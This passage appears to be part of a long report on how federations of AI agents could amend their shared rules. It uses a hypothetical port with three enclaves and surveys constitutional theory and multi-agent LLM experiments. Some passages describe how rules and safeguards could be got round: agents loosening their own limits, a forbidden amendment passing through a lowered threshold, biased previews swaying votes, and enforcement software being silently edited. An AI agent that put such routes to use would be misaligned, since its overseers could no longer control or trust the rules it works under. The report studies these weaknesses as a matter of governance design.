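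A and B can meet the two-thirds threshold without C, since together they have exactly 18 agents. A rule requiring *more* than two-thirds would force them to win over at least one of C's agents. Schwartzberg (2013) challenges the common assumption that supermajority rules are necessary for stability, consensus and the protection of minorities. The port gives one reason to doubt the assumption about minorities. Its rule lets any ten agents block a change, whether or not they belong to the group that needs protection, and it doesn't help C if the other 18 agree.

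Requiring every enclave to agree protects C, but it also lets C refuse 90 minutes until the carriers grant it something unrelated, such as priority for inspections. A or B can do the same when C wants a change.

A double majority stops a minority of eight agents from passing a motion, and stops a company from winning a vote just by adding agents. But it requires two counts, and ten agents can defeat a motion that the other 17 support. Similarly, Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Bicameral Legislature* that a second house of parliament makes decisions harder to reach, and that there is little reason to have one unless it represents people on a significantly different basis.

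At the port as it stands, counting enclaves as well as agents may add nothing. If enclaves vote as blocks, any two of them have 18 agents, which gives them a majority of both agents and enclaves. The second count matters when enclaves differ in size. If A had 27 agents and B and C had nine each, A could not pass a change alone because it is only one enclave, and B and C could not pass one without A because they would have too few agents. Every change would need A and at least one partner. But A could try to gain votes by splitting into three subsidiaries, so the federation would need a rule about what counts as an enclave, and probably a demanding procedure for changing that rule.

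### Amending a contract that others rely on

*Layered Boundary Evolution*, the sequel to Sempf's *Cross-Domain Governance*, proposes that amending a contract between two enclaves should require both to agree, and that amending the global constitution should require every member to agree. Other federations might let an agreed majority amend their common rules. Like its predecessor, the essay describes one practitioner's design and does not test it against alternatives.

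Suppose A and B agree on 90 minutes in their own contract. They don't need C's consent, but C uses the same berths. When A keeps a berth for 90 minutes, a cargo inspection may wait half an hour longer, even though C's contracts still specify 60. Requiring both parties to consent protects only those parties. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, A and B have reduced their decision-making costs and imposed an external cost on C.

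Sempf adds that an amendment cannot give either party more authority than the original contract did. On a strict reading, A and B could shorten their limit to 45 minutes and later return to 60, but to raise it to 90 they would have to replace the contract. The condition prevents authority from growing through a series of amendments, but it has little effect if the same two parties can sign a new contract at any time.

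A contract can also fail without anyone amending it. Suppose A and B's contract lets B ask A's arrivals team to give up a berth in an emergency. A then dissolves that team and divides its duties between its other two teams. A needs no permission for this internal change, but the contract still names the old team, so B's next emergency request reaches nobody. Sempf calls such a contract "silently broken" and proposes that a record of any internal change must go to every party whose contract refers to the altered authority.

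The proposed software would prepare a change in an inactive copy of the rules, check it, and then either switch to the new version in one step or discard it. Phone makers use a similar method for system updates, so that a failed update leaves the old system working. The check covers the federation's global rules and whether the change expands authority when it should not. It does not obviously cover contracts with other enclaves, so A's reorganisation could pass the check. A could avoid this by testing each contract against the new version before switching and giving B time to reply. Sempf leaves the full mechanism to a later essay.

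Timing causes trouble even when everybody knows about a change. An agent may be halfway through planning a booking when the limit falls from 60 minutes to 45. Sempf requires the rules to stay constant throughout one stretch of reasoning, but the software reloads them every five minutes and can't guarantee that they will stay constant for longer than that. An agent that plans for more than five minutes could start under one limit and act under another. Artikis lets designers specify whether repealing a rule also cancels its earlier effects, and the port would have to decide this for bookings already on the calendar before it makes its first amendment.

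The two designs differ on who may authorise a change. Sempf holds that nobody may authorise a change to the scope of their own authority, and leaves the design and approval of such changes to people. This guards against agents loosening their own limits. In Artikis's procedure, the agents bound by a rule vote on it, which gives a say to those who know how the rule works in practice. The port could combine the two by letting agents propose and debate amendments while the three companies vote, although the companies would still be voting on limits that bind them.

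### Keeping the losing side's text

A vote normally keeps one version of a rule and leaves no official record of the alternative. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping both versions. The constitution it describes is a document for training a national language model, with Denmark as the example, and people rather than agents propose its provisions. A federation of agents could also use the procedure.

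Each provision has one of three statuses. It is settled if deliberation produces a text that no one materially objects to. It is contested if good-faith disagreement persists. The document then records a primary version and one or more minority versions, along with who supported each and why. A provision is underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave the matter open, for example because the model will operate under conflicting national laws.

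Any participant may request contested status for a provision, but a deliberative committee decides whether to grant it. The proposer must show that the disagreement survives informed discussion, is held by a constituency and not just by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. The committee reviews contested provisions at regular intervals and can return one to settled status or make a minority version the primary one. The same committee must draft both versions, because Beltoft and colleagues expect a separate body to write worse minority texts.

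At the port, the document could record both A's and B's readings of "at a time". A later amendment could then take its text from the record, and a series of such records would show if C's position lost year after year. But the record would not settle whether the booking software should accept A's second hour. Beltoft and colleagues leave that to the people who train and deploy a system, who might have it present several views, follow the primary version by default or refer the case to a person. Presenting several views would not help when a ship is waiting for an answer.

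A computer simulation tested the committee's resistance to bad actors. It had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half model developers and half citizens drawn by lot. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens proposed provisions, which the simulation had secretly labelled harmful or harmless. Honest committee members judged harm correctly 85% of the time, and bad ones almost always voted the wrong way. A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the final document were harmless.

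The process was robust, meaning that at least 95% of runs passed, when up to 55% of the citizens were bad actors who proposed harmful provisions. The limit was 80% when the bad actors instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, and 65% when half of them used each method. With 60% bad actors proposing harmful provisions, the median document was 98% harmless, but more than a quarter of the runs failed. A likely reason is that the lottery took place only once per run, so an unlucky committee stayed in office throughout.

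Much of the protection came from the developers, whom the simulation assumed to be honest. When at least 75% of citizens were bad actors and used both methods, the median share of harmless provisions depended on how many seats developers held:

| Developers' share of seats | Harmless provisions (median) |
|---|---|
| 0% or 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% or 100% | 100% |

A trusted majority can protect the document if its members deserve that trust, which is an assumption of the simulation. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that giving developers 75% of the seats would reduce the citizens' real power. At the port, the equivalent would be to give most of the votes to one party that everyone assumes is honest, but A, B and C are unlikely to agree on one.

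Even with no bad actors, the committee ended with an average backlog of 465 items, and only 77% of harmless proposals entered the document. It could handle 20 items a round and received 20 new proposals a round, so every claim of disagreement lengthened the queue. These figures reflect the chosen capacity more than the procedure, but a federation of fast-moving agents could easily set its capacity too low in the same way.

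Beltoft and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the probabilities they chose, and they have not tried the process with real participants or trained a model on its output. The simulation never compares documents with and without contested provisions, so it provides no evidence that recording dissent improves a document. It also assumes that bad actors work independently, which is its least suitable assumption for AI agents. Nine agents that take instructions from one company, or run on the same model, may all make the same harmful proposal and vote for it.

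## What AI agents do when they make their own rules

The citizens in Beltoft and colleagues' simulation followed fixed probabilities, so we can learn little from them about how language-model agents would behave. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents voted on rules, wrote laws as computer code or settled into conventions that nobody had enacted.

### Voted rules and imposed rules

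Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that agents vote for with rules that an outside search finds and imposes on them. Every run had six agents in two teams of three, all using GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agents played one of three games:

- In the gridworld, they moved around a 6 × 6 grid for 80 turns and gathered wood, stone and gems for their team's building project. They could also attack or steal from each other.
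- In the public goods game, each agent received 10 tokens in each of 40 rounds and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The software multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the surviving agents. An agent could also pay to punish another, and each token it spent cost the target three.
- In the trading game, agents with private stocks of goods and private goals offered each other swaps for 40 turns.

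Every ten turns, the software eliminated whichever agent was doing worst.

Some groups played with no constitution. Others started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments, which the group adopted by simple majority without debating first. The remaining groups received a constitution that the search had found beforehand, and they could not change it. The main comparison had 90 runs, ten for each combination of game and condition. Another 90 runs varied the multiplier in the public goods game.

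A stability score summarises how each run went:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, V is the share of agents that survive and C is conflict, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the public goods game, P compares the agents' average wealth with what they would earn if everyone contributed everything, and C is the share of tokens spent on punishment. A run with P = 0.8, V = 1/3 and C = 0.1 would score 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.48.

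Survival doesn't affect the comparisons, because the elimination schedule determines how many agents survive. Two of the six agents always survive the 40-turn games, and none survive the gridworld. The highest possible score is therefore 0.6 in the 40-turn games and 0.5 in the gridworld.

| Game | No constitution | Voted rules | Imposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
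| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The imposed rules clearly did best in the first two games. Voted rules beat no rules in the public goods game, but their lead in the gridworld could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). In trading, none of the differences was statistically significant. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a good trade depends on what the other party wants, so general rules add little to case-by-case judgement.

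### When the incentives change

The search was for rules that worked when the software multiplied the pool by 1.5. If all six agents contribute 10 tokens at that rate, each gets back 15. At a multiplier of 0.75, each gets back only 7.5 and would do better to keep the original 10, but the imposed constitution still required them to contribute everything.

| Total return on each token contributed | No constitution | Voted rules | Imposed rules |
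|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The imposed rules went from best to worst, although their score barely changed. Productivity is measured relative to what full contribution would earn at the same multiplier, so agents that always contribute everything get about the same score even when their income falls by half. For the same reason, only scores in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

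The agents that voted could see the new multiplier and adapt their rules to it. But the comparison was between amendable rules and fixed ones, and running the search again at 0.75 would probably have produced different rules. The result is therefore better evidence for letting somebody amend the rules than for letting the agents write them. Niranjani and colleagues propose starting with rules from a search and letting the agents amend them, but they did not test this.

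### Penalties that nobody enforced

The constitution imposed in the public goods game required each agent to contribute 10 tokens, announce that it would do so, and spend one token punishing a player that had contributed less in the previous round. In the 30 main runs with voting, no agent proposed that agents should pay to punish each other. But only ten of those runs were public goods games, and the other games had no special action for punishing.

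The voting agents did adopt some penalties in 29 of the 30 runs, such as a 5% cut in an agent's share for contributing too little. They expected the system to apply these penalties, but nothing in the software did. In the terms used for the port, these rules relied on an institutional power that nobody held.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. The 29 runs suggest a narrower explanation, that agents will write penalties into their rules but do not think to carry them out themselves. The search also had advantages that could account for some of the difference. Its instructions included the scoring formula, while the printed instructions for proposing and voting did not, and it could test rules in many simulated games before the one that counted.

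It is also doubtful that punishment made the imposed rules work. At a multiplier of 1.0, contributions do not change the group's total wealth, so any loss probably comes from punishment. The run-by-run results imply that agents lost about 13% of their wealth to punishment with no constitution, 3% with voted rules and almost none with imposed rules. (The appendix's captions report no conflict in any public goods run, but the printed scores add up only if some agents punished others.) The agents under the imposed rules, which required punishment, apparently punished least. The threat may have deterred them from holding back tokens, or they may have just followed the instruction to contribute 10. Testing the other two rules without the punishment rule would distinguish these explanations.

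### How a search finds a constitution

Kumar, Saito and colleagues introduced the search method and the stability score in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). A language model reads a constitution, its score and a log of what the agents did, then rewrites some of the rules. The software scores the new version by running it in a simulated society. Higher-scoring constitutions are more likely to be the starting point for the next round of changes.

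The search ran for 30 iterations. It kept three separate populations of ten constitutions to avoid settling on one idea too early. Every five iterations, it copied the best 20% of each population to the others. The best score rose from 0.104 in the first iteration to 0.577 in the twenty-third, when a "deposit first" rule appeared. Under this rule, an agent carrying materials its team needs must deliver them before doing anything else.

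In a 40-turn version of the gridworld, the final constitution scored 0.556 on average. Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt averaged 0.332, rules to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249, and rules that encouraged sabotage scored zero. Social actions, mainly messages, made up 62.2% of all actions under the helpful-harmless-honest rules and 0.9% under the final constitution, because agents that reliably gathered and delivered had little need to talk.

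The winning rules are specific, which makes them easier for agents to follow but ties them to one game. They also reflect whatever the score rewards, and the score used here ignores how agents divide the proceeds and whether they would accept the rules. A search that maximised the number of ships through the port might produce a rule that C's inspections must always wait. Whoever chooses the score would then have more influence over the rules than any of the agents. Kumar, Niranjani and Tan worked on both studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

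### Rescue laws that the agents voted down

Software did enforce the laws in Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). In its simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round to survive. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity.

After fishing, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, fine members, move savings between them or remove someone from the group. The software tests each law on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for repair. The agents then see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the law's immediate effects, and decide by majority vote. Laws that pass run automatically in every later round until the agents repeal or amend them.

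Rehm ran each of eight models five times per condition, for 40 runs per condition. The main measure was how often a group reached round 12 without anyone starving. Deliberate removal did not count as starvation, so a group could expel four of its five members and still count as a success.

- With plenty of fish, the lake could supply 50 units a round and the agents needed 35. Groups succeeded in 52.5% of runs without lawmaking and 75.0% with it. The improvement is only suggestive, because it was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21).
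- When capacity fell to 65, the agents could all survive only by saving early. Groups succeeded in 5.0% of runs with or without lawmaking.
- When capacity fell to 56, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. No group succeeded without lawmaking, and one of 40 succeeded with it.

The agents proposed plenty of laws that would have reduced the number of mouths to feed, but they rejected nearly all of them. These are the totals for the three conditions with lawmaking:

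| Type of law | Proposed | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 1,012 | 358 (35.4%) |
| Welfare, such as sharing savings | 641 | 150 (23.4%) |
| Removal, with a victim named in the preview | 366 | 6 (1.6%) |
| Removal, with no victim named in the preview | 98 | 7 (7.1%) |
| Other | 54 | 10 (18.5%) |

In the harshest condition, 118 of the removal laws had previews that named victims, and two of those laws passed. The lake could support four of the five agents, so removing one would have been enough, but 91 of the 118 laws would have removed at least two. Only one of those 91 passed. It removed four agents, including its author, by a vote of 3–2, with three of the four victims in favour. The group that passed it was the only one in this condition to finish without starvation. The law's description mentioned a lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been in the game. Voters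 saw only the summary and the preview.

Rehm then tried three changes in the harshest condition. Letting the models reason at greater length raised the success rate to 27.5%, and all 11 successful groups had removed members. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, but ten of those 11 groups kept all five members and shared the treasury. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote led to a success rate of 15.0%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. That agent enacted every removal law proposed, so voting was not the only obstacle. However, these groups passed slightly fewer laws than groups that voted.

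### How the ballot changes the vote

To find out why laws to remove agents failed, Rehm took one law from an earlier run, changed only its details and presentation, and collected 2,382 usable ballots. When the preview named an agent that the law would remove immediately, 8.3% of ballots approved the law. When the removal depended on a later condition and the preview showed no effects, approval rose to 54.7%.

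Approval was still just 15.0% when the preview left out the victim's name and showed only that the law would remove one agent immediately, so the name was not the main reason. The voters had not overlooked the deferred removal either, since two-thirds of their written explanations mentioned it. Telling them whom a deferred law would remove reduced approval to 32.6%, still well above the figure for immediate removal.

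Someone proposing an amendment at the port could exploit the same weakness. Suppose A proposes to suspend inspections whenever more than ten ships are waiting, and the enclaves vote on a day when only two are. A preview based on that day's traffic would show no effect on C. The port could guard against this by also testing amendments against traffic from its busiest days.

Standing instructions mattered even more in a separate set of ballots. Under the harshest conditions, agents voted 34% of the time to accept a law that would remove them. A note praising duty to the community raised this to 91%, while a note urging self-interest reduced it to 2.5%. Each company at the port writes its own agents' instructions, so it could decide much of the vote before any debate began.

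### Rules that nobody enacts

Agents can also come to follow a shared rule without proposing or voting on one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested this with a naming game. The software repeatedly picks two agents at random from a group of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, but nobody tells it that it belongs to a larger group.

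The researchers tested four models, and with each, the whole group eventually settled on a single letter. Three of the models took no more than 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Each agent was only trying to match its current partner, not to create a group-wide convention.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents using Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third encounter, this had risen to 56.3%. The agents had started to react differently to equivalent experiences. After one sequence of failed matches, they chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same sequence with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Later encounters reinforced the difference until the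 whole group usually settled on M. Testing each agent alone at the start would not reveal this bias.

Once a group had a convention, the researchers added committed agents, which always used the other letter. To change the convention, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. The 2% figure comes from groups of 48, so it amounts to a single agent. Groups using Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

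Experiments with people give a narrower range. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment with 194 participants in ten groups, which Ashery and colleagues cite as evidence for a threshold of about 25%. The range among language models is too wide to safely apply the human figure to them.

Critics argued that the naming-game results could not be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces what it read about such games during training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) says this objection overlooks the collective biases and the tipping points. The biases are the better evidence against it because the favoured letters differed between models, whereas a model could have read about tipping points in earlier research.

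Suppose all 27 agents at the port habitually leave ten minutes between bookings, and A then tells its nine agents never to leave a gap. Those nine are a third of the population, which is above the human threshold but within the range for language models, so the outcome could depend on which models B and C use. If the habit disappears, A will have changed how the port works without amending the 60-minute rule or giving B and C a vote. The comparison is loose, though, because every letter in the naming game is equally good, whereas B's agents would have a reason to resist a habit that keeps B's ships waiting.

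### An experiment with unequal enclaves

None of these experiments tested groups nested inside other groups. The six agents in the first study belonged to teams, but the teams had no rules of their own. Every run used one model for all its agents, so they may have agreed because they shared tendencies. No agent answered to a company whose interests conflicted with those of the others.

The agents also could not change how they made rules. They could amend a catch limit by majority vote but could not replace majority voting with unanimity. In the lake simulation, expelling a member ended its vote, but no law could take the vote away from a member that stayed. In Ostrom's terms, the agents changed operational rules while the collective-choice rules stayed fixed. Rehm lists other voting thresholds, control of the agenda and constitutional amendment among the conditions that could change his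 results.

An experiment modelled on the port could address these gaps. It would have three enclaves of nine agents, each with its own internal rules, a different model and instructions to reduce its company's delays. All would start with the same 60-minute limit. In some runs all three enclaves would have to agree to change the limit, in others any two could change it, and in others one could change it alone. The researchers would rotate the models and the power to amend among the enclaves to separate the effect of having that power from the effects of the model and of being a carrier.

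In half the runs, the booking software would reject anything over the limit. In the other half, agents would know the limit but could break it. Twenty runs for each of the six combinations would make 120 runs. Niranjani and colleagues report that a run with six agents took roughly two hours. If the time grows in proportion to the number of agents, 120 runs with 27 agents would take about 1,100 hours in total, though researchers could do many runs at once.

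The experiment would mainly measure how far the limit moves, how long each enclave waits and how often its agents break the rule. Changing the traffic halfway through would test whether the enclaves with power adapt the limit for everyone or only for themselves. If enclaves without a vote broke the limit more often, that would suggest that having a say in the rules affects compliance. If they obeyed it just as often while their delays grew, a federation could not infer from their obedience that the rule was working for them.

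## Limits on what an amendment may change

Letting the port's agents change the voting rule itself, which none of those experiments allowed, creates a new risk. Suppose 21 of the 27 agents must agree to change the 60-minute berth limit, but only 14 must agree to change that requirement. Any 14 agents could then lower the requirement to 14 and raise the berth limit in the next vote. The usual protection is entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to amend than ordinary rules, or impossible to amend.

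### Four kinds of limit

At the port, limits on amendments might look like this:

- A harder procedure. A simple majority of 14 agents can change the berth limit, but changing the voting rule takes 21 agents and 30 days' notice.
- An unamendable core. No amendment may shut an enclave out of the berths altogether, even if all 27 agents vote for it.
- A bar on approving one's own gain. If A asks for priority at berth 1, only B and C decide.
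- A ban on widening authority while facts are unconfirmed. If the berth sensors fail and nobody knows which ships are alongside, the port may shorten bookings but may not lengthen them until somebody has checked.

*Layered Boundary Evolution*, Sempf's essay on amendment, gives the United States as an example of a harder procedure. An amendment there normally needs approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and then from three-quarters of the states. For changes in who holds authority, the essay also requires that no one approve their own gain and that the ban on widening apply.

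Both requirements are harder to apply than they look. Raising the common limit from 60 minutes to 90 benefits both A and B. If both have to stand aside, C decides alone, although C has its own reasons to refuse. Excluding members who would benefit works better when one member wants a privilege than when a general rule affects everybody.

The ban on widening has a similar difficulty, because 90-minute bookings give the carriers more authority over the berths and C less. The port would have to define widening in advance, perhaps by counting any longer booking as wider, whoever gains from it. The ban also rests on the assumption that a mistaken restriction does less harm than a mistaken permission. That is plausible for berths, because a booking that is too short delays a ship, while one that is too long could send two ships to the same quay.

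### A forbidden amendment that still took effect

Artikis gives an example run of his voting procedure in which breaking a limit brings only a penalty. Agents that share a resource need 75% of the votes to change the rules for sharing it. Five of the six first vote to replace this threshold with a simple majority. One agent then proposes a change to the sharing rules, and three of five voters support it. That is now enough to pass the proposal, which would have needed four votes under the old threshold.

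The rules forbade that proposal, and the agent that made it was sanctioned. The change took effect anyway, because the agent had the institutional power to propose it, even without permission, and the vote that followed was valid.

The port therefore has to decide whether to punish an agent for proposing a forbidden change or to make the change void. Punishment deters only when the penalty outweighs the benefit of the change. If 90-minute bookings save A 200 hours of waiting a year, A might accept losing its vote for a month to get them. To prevent the change, the port would have to remove the power to propose it, so that the registrar ignores the proposal and no votes on it count. Artikis takes this approach to the three inconsistent rule sets, which no agent has the power to propose. The advantage of punishment is that a useful amendment can still pass if the limit turns out to be a mistake,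 and the port can forgive the proposer later.

The run also shows why the voting rule needs protection. Let q be the share of votes that it takes to change a rule, and p the share that it takes to change q. A group with p of the votes can first lower q and then change the rule, so the rule's real protection is

min(p, q)

A rule of change therefore needs at least as much protection as the rules it protects. Equal protection would not have stopped Artikis's agents from lowering the threshold, because the five votes out of six for doing so also exceeded 75%. If the same six agents took part throughout, at least one of the two that lost the second vote had earlier voted to lower the threshold. It may not have foreseen how the others would use the lower threshold. Rehm's ballots showed a related weakness, with far more support for removing a member later than for removing one immediately. Setting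 a higher threshold for changing the voting rule, and delaying when the change takes effect, would give such voters a chance to reconsider.

### Can a rule of change authorise its own replacement?

Suppose the port's voting rule requires all three enclaves to consent to any amendment, and all three now agree that two should be enough. They have no other procedure, so they use the old rule to replace itself. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, examines whether this makes sense. The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross had argued that it does not, on the view that a legal change works like a deduction:

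- Rule: an amendment is valid if, and only if, all three enclaves consent.
- Fact: all three have consented to a rule under which any two are enough.
- Conclusion: an amendment is valid if any two enclaves consent.

The conclusion contradicts the rule it depends on, which cannot happen in ordinary logic if the argument is valid and its premises are consistent. The problem is worse when the rule of change is the highest in its system, and worst when the new version is written to be irrevocable.

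The most common answer, which the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave, is that the old and new rules never apply at the same time. The port stops requiring three consents at the moment it starts requiring two. Suber replies that this prevents two conflicting laws from being in force together but does not repair the deduction, which still either derives a rule from its opposite or drops a premise halfway through.

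Ross's solution was an unwritten higher rule that authorises the replacement of the amending clause. This avoids the contradiction, but no rule ranks above the higher rule, so nobody can ever change it. Ross also required every valid change to rest on an earlier, higher rule. Suber points out that no legal system could then have started, because its first rule would have needed another before it.

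Another answer borrows a distinction that the philosopher J. L. Mackie drew about an all-powerful god. A "continuing" power can do anything except permanently limit itself, while a "self-embracing" power can permanently limit itself but is then bound by that limit. British lawyers have debated a practical version of this question, whether the House of Lords, whose consent would ordinarily be necessary, can vote to abolish itself irrevocably. Suber accepts that the distinction clarifies the options but denies that it removes the contradiction. A result that conflicts with a rule still conflicts with it even if the rule authorised that result. A later generation may also refuse to treat the limit as permanent.

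A federation could avoid strict self-amendment, in which a rule is used to replace itself, by having two procedures that amend each other. At the port, the companies could amend the agents' voting rule, and the agents could amend the companies'. Suber calls this the see-saw method. However, the two procedures may not be able to reach every result the members might want.

His own answer starts from what legal systems do. He found that 47 of the 50 American states had used an amending clause to amend itself, with little controversy. In his view, a rule is valid when the people and officials of a legal system accept it in practice. They can accept a change that a logician would reject, and they can stop accepting a rule declared permanent, so no rule is absolutely immutable, although some may never change.

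The record of the states is good evidence that self-amendment can be lawful, but it does not settle the matter for software, which has no officials to overlook a contradiction. Software hardly needs them in practice. Artikis's formal language describes a system as a series of system states, so a program can check a vote against the threshold in one state and apply the new threshold from the next. Suber himself suspected that a logic that tracked time might remove the contradiction, though not on Ross's strict terms. Hart's answer is probably good enough for someone writing the port's voting software.

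Acceptance matters more when a design includes a rule that nobody is supposed to change. Sempf treats unamendable clauses as one way real constitutions resolve the paradox, and holds that the mechanism for change must itself stay fixed. Suber argues almost the opposite, that law can tolerate paradox but not immutability. The two positions are easier to reconcile for AI agents than for citizens, because a rule the agents cannot change may still be open to change by others. In Artikis's design, the agents cannot amend the top level of rules, but the companies that run the software can replace it.

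### Protected cores in Germany and India

Article 79(3) of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the country's constitution, bars amendments that affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democratic government. It also bars amendments that affect the country's division into states or the states' part in making laws. Other amendments need two-thirds of both houses of parliament, but no majority can override these limits. The Federal Constitutional Court can declare an amendment void if it violates them.

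Most German constitutional lawyers treat Article 79(3) as protecting itself by implication, although it does not list itself among the things it protects. They reject the literal reading, under which parliament could repeal the article with a two-thirds vote and then amend whatever it had protected, much as Artikis's agents lowered their threshold first. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* uses the term "self-entrenched" for a rule that protects itself. His simplest example is a clause stating that neither a certain rule nor the clause itself may change.

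Sempf explains the German article as a response to the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. He describes the act as valid under the amendment rules of the time, but this is doubtful because the government had arrested Communist deputies or driven them into hiding before the vote, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber. An unamendable clause would have given a court grounds to reject the act, but such a clause does little once a government can arrest the people who would apply it.

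India's constitution has no comparable list. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". The court decides case by case what belongs to that structure, and it has included judicial review and free elections.

Parliament tried to remove the limit in 1976 by amending the amending article to say that its power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. In *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), the court struck those clauses down, reasoning that a body cannot use a limited power to amend to give itself an unlimited one. Applied to the self-amendment problem, this reasoning means that a rule of change may authorise many changes to itself, but not the removal of the limits that came with it. Critics object that the judges found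 those limits in a text that does not state them. Who should make the final decision is a separate dispute.

Each approach would suit different rules at the port. A program can apply a written list, and members know in advance what the list protects, but the list may miss a threat the founders did not imagine. If the list requires only that every enclave have access to the berths, an amendment could leave C with one slot a week, at three in the morning. Someone applying a basic-structure test could reject that amendment, but A and B would not know where the limit was until they had crossed it.

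Even a rule with fixed wording can change. Suber's *Amendment by Interpretation* explains that an interpreter amends a law by reading an implied exception into language that states none. Someone might decide that the port's guarantee of access does not cover an enclave with unpaid fees. C could then lose its berths without a vote or any change to the text.

### Deciding how hard each rule should be to amend

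Ghoroghi's July 2026 definition of a constitution for AI agents requires that the rules be entrenched, bind every agent, govern lower rules and have separate machinery to enforce them. Few of the designs so far meet all four requirements. Sempf's federation lacks separate enforcement, because each organisation applies the global rules to itself. A port would lack it too if A's engineers could edit the program that checks amendments. Ghoroghi says entrenchment means nothing if somebody can silently alter the enforcement layer, and asks for a record of every change to it.

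He also treats how hard each rule is to amend as a design choice. Formal systems can already represent rules that are hard to change, but he finds that they have no theory of which rules should be. Conditions change in ways that nobody can assign probabilities to, so a society needs to be able to revise some rules easily and protect others. His paper works through a hypothetical case with two levels of difficulty, but it does not supply the missing theory either.

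The case is an office building on a hot afternoon. At 13:20 an agent for the electricity grid offers to pay the building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts from 14:00 to 16:00. The building operator's agent proposes running the cooling less. An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C. The tenants' agent can raise the upper limit by one degree for a paid event, and this amendment needs only a record of its consent. A higher, entrenched rule sets a ceiling of 28°C. Changing that ceiling requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

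A separate program simulates each plan before any command reaches the cooling system. For the operator's first plan, it predicts a peak of 27.5°C, which exceeds the relaxed limit of 27°C. With a one-degree margin of error, the temperature could reach 28.5°C and break the entrenched ceiling too, so the program blocks the plan. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building beforehand and deliver a smaller reduction. The predicted peak falls to 26.9°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the program accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request.

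The example shows why a rule can be easy to amend without being unsafe. The tenants' agent can move the comfort limit in seconds because a mistake cannot take the rooms past 28°C. The port could do the same by letting agents adjust the berth limit to traffic by simple majority, anywhere between 30 and 90 minutes, and requiring all three companies to agree on anything outside that range.

Ghoroghi enforces some limits by blocking forbidden actions and others by checking for breaches afterwards. Blocking suits the heat limit because overheating harms people immediately and the program can predict it within seconds. For the building's carbon allowance, an auditor checks meter readings instead, because one afternoon adds little carbon and the forecasts are too uncertain to justify blocking a plan. Persistent breaches of the allowance can lead to penalties and eventually exclusion.

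All the building's figures are illustrative. Ghoroghi concedes that prediction errors in real buildings are often larger, and that the method may not extend to rules that sensors cannot observe. A rule that berth allocation must be fair, for example, would be much harder to check than a temperature. Choosing how many enclaves must agree is easier, and Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off between the harm from bad decisions and the effort of negotiation offers a starting point.

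### Testing an amendment before it takes effect

Protected rules are of little use if the port discovers a violation only after the new rules are running. In staged amendment, which Sempf adapts from phone updates, the software checks an inactive copy of the new rules before switching to it. It confirms that nobody has tampered with the copy, then tests it against the protected rules.

Suppose A proposes an amendment that sets a 90-minute limit for carriers and also ends C's right to book. The amendment fails the test because it would shut an enclave out of the berths, so the current rules stay in force. A can remove the clause about C and try again. An amendment passes if it breaks no protected rule, so the 90-minute limit alone would pass even if it left B's ships waiting all day.

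The port could borrow a further safeguard from phone updates. A phone returns to its old version if the new one does not confirm within a set time that it is working. It is easy to tell whether a phone has started, but the port would have to decide what counts as a working rule. For example, it could run the 90-minute limit for two weeks and restore the 60-minute limit automatically if the average wait rose by more than an hour. B and C might accept such a trial even if they would refuse a permanent change. The parties should agree on the measure before the trial starts, since afterwards each will know which measure favours it.

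Rollback, the return to the previous version, restores the rules but doesn't undo the effects of the trial, such as a ship missing its tide. The calendar may also contain 90-minute bookings for the following week, and the port has to decide whether to honour them. Earlier rulings may need review too. Sempf recommends that any change in who holds authority trigger a review of every past ruling that refers to the changed part.

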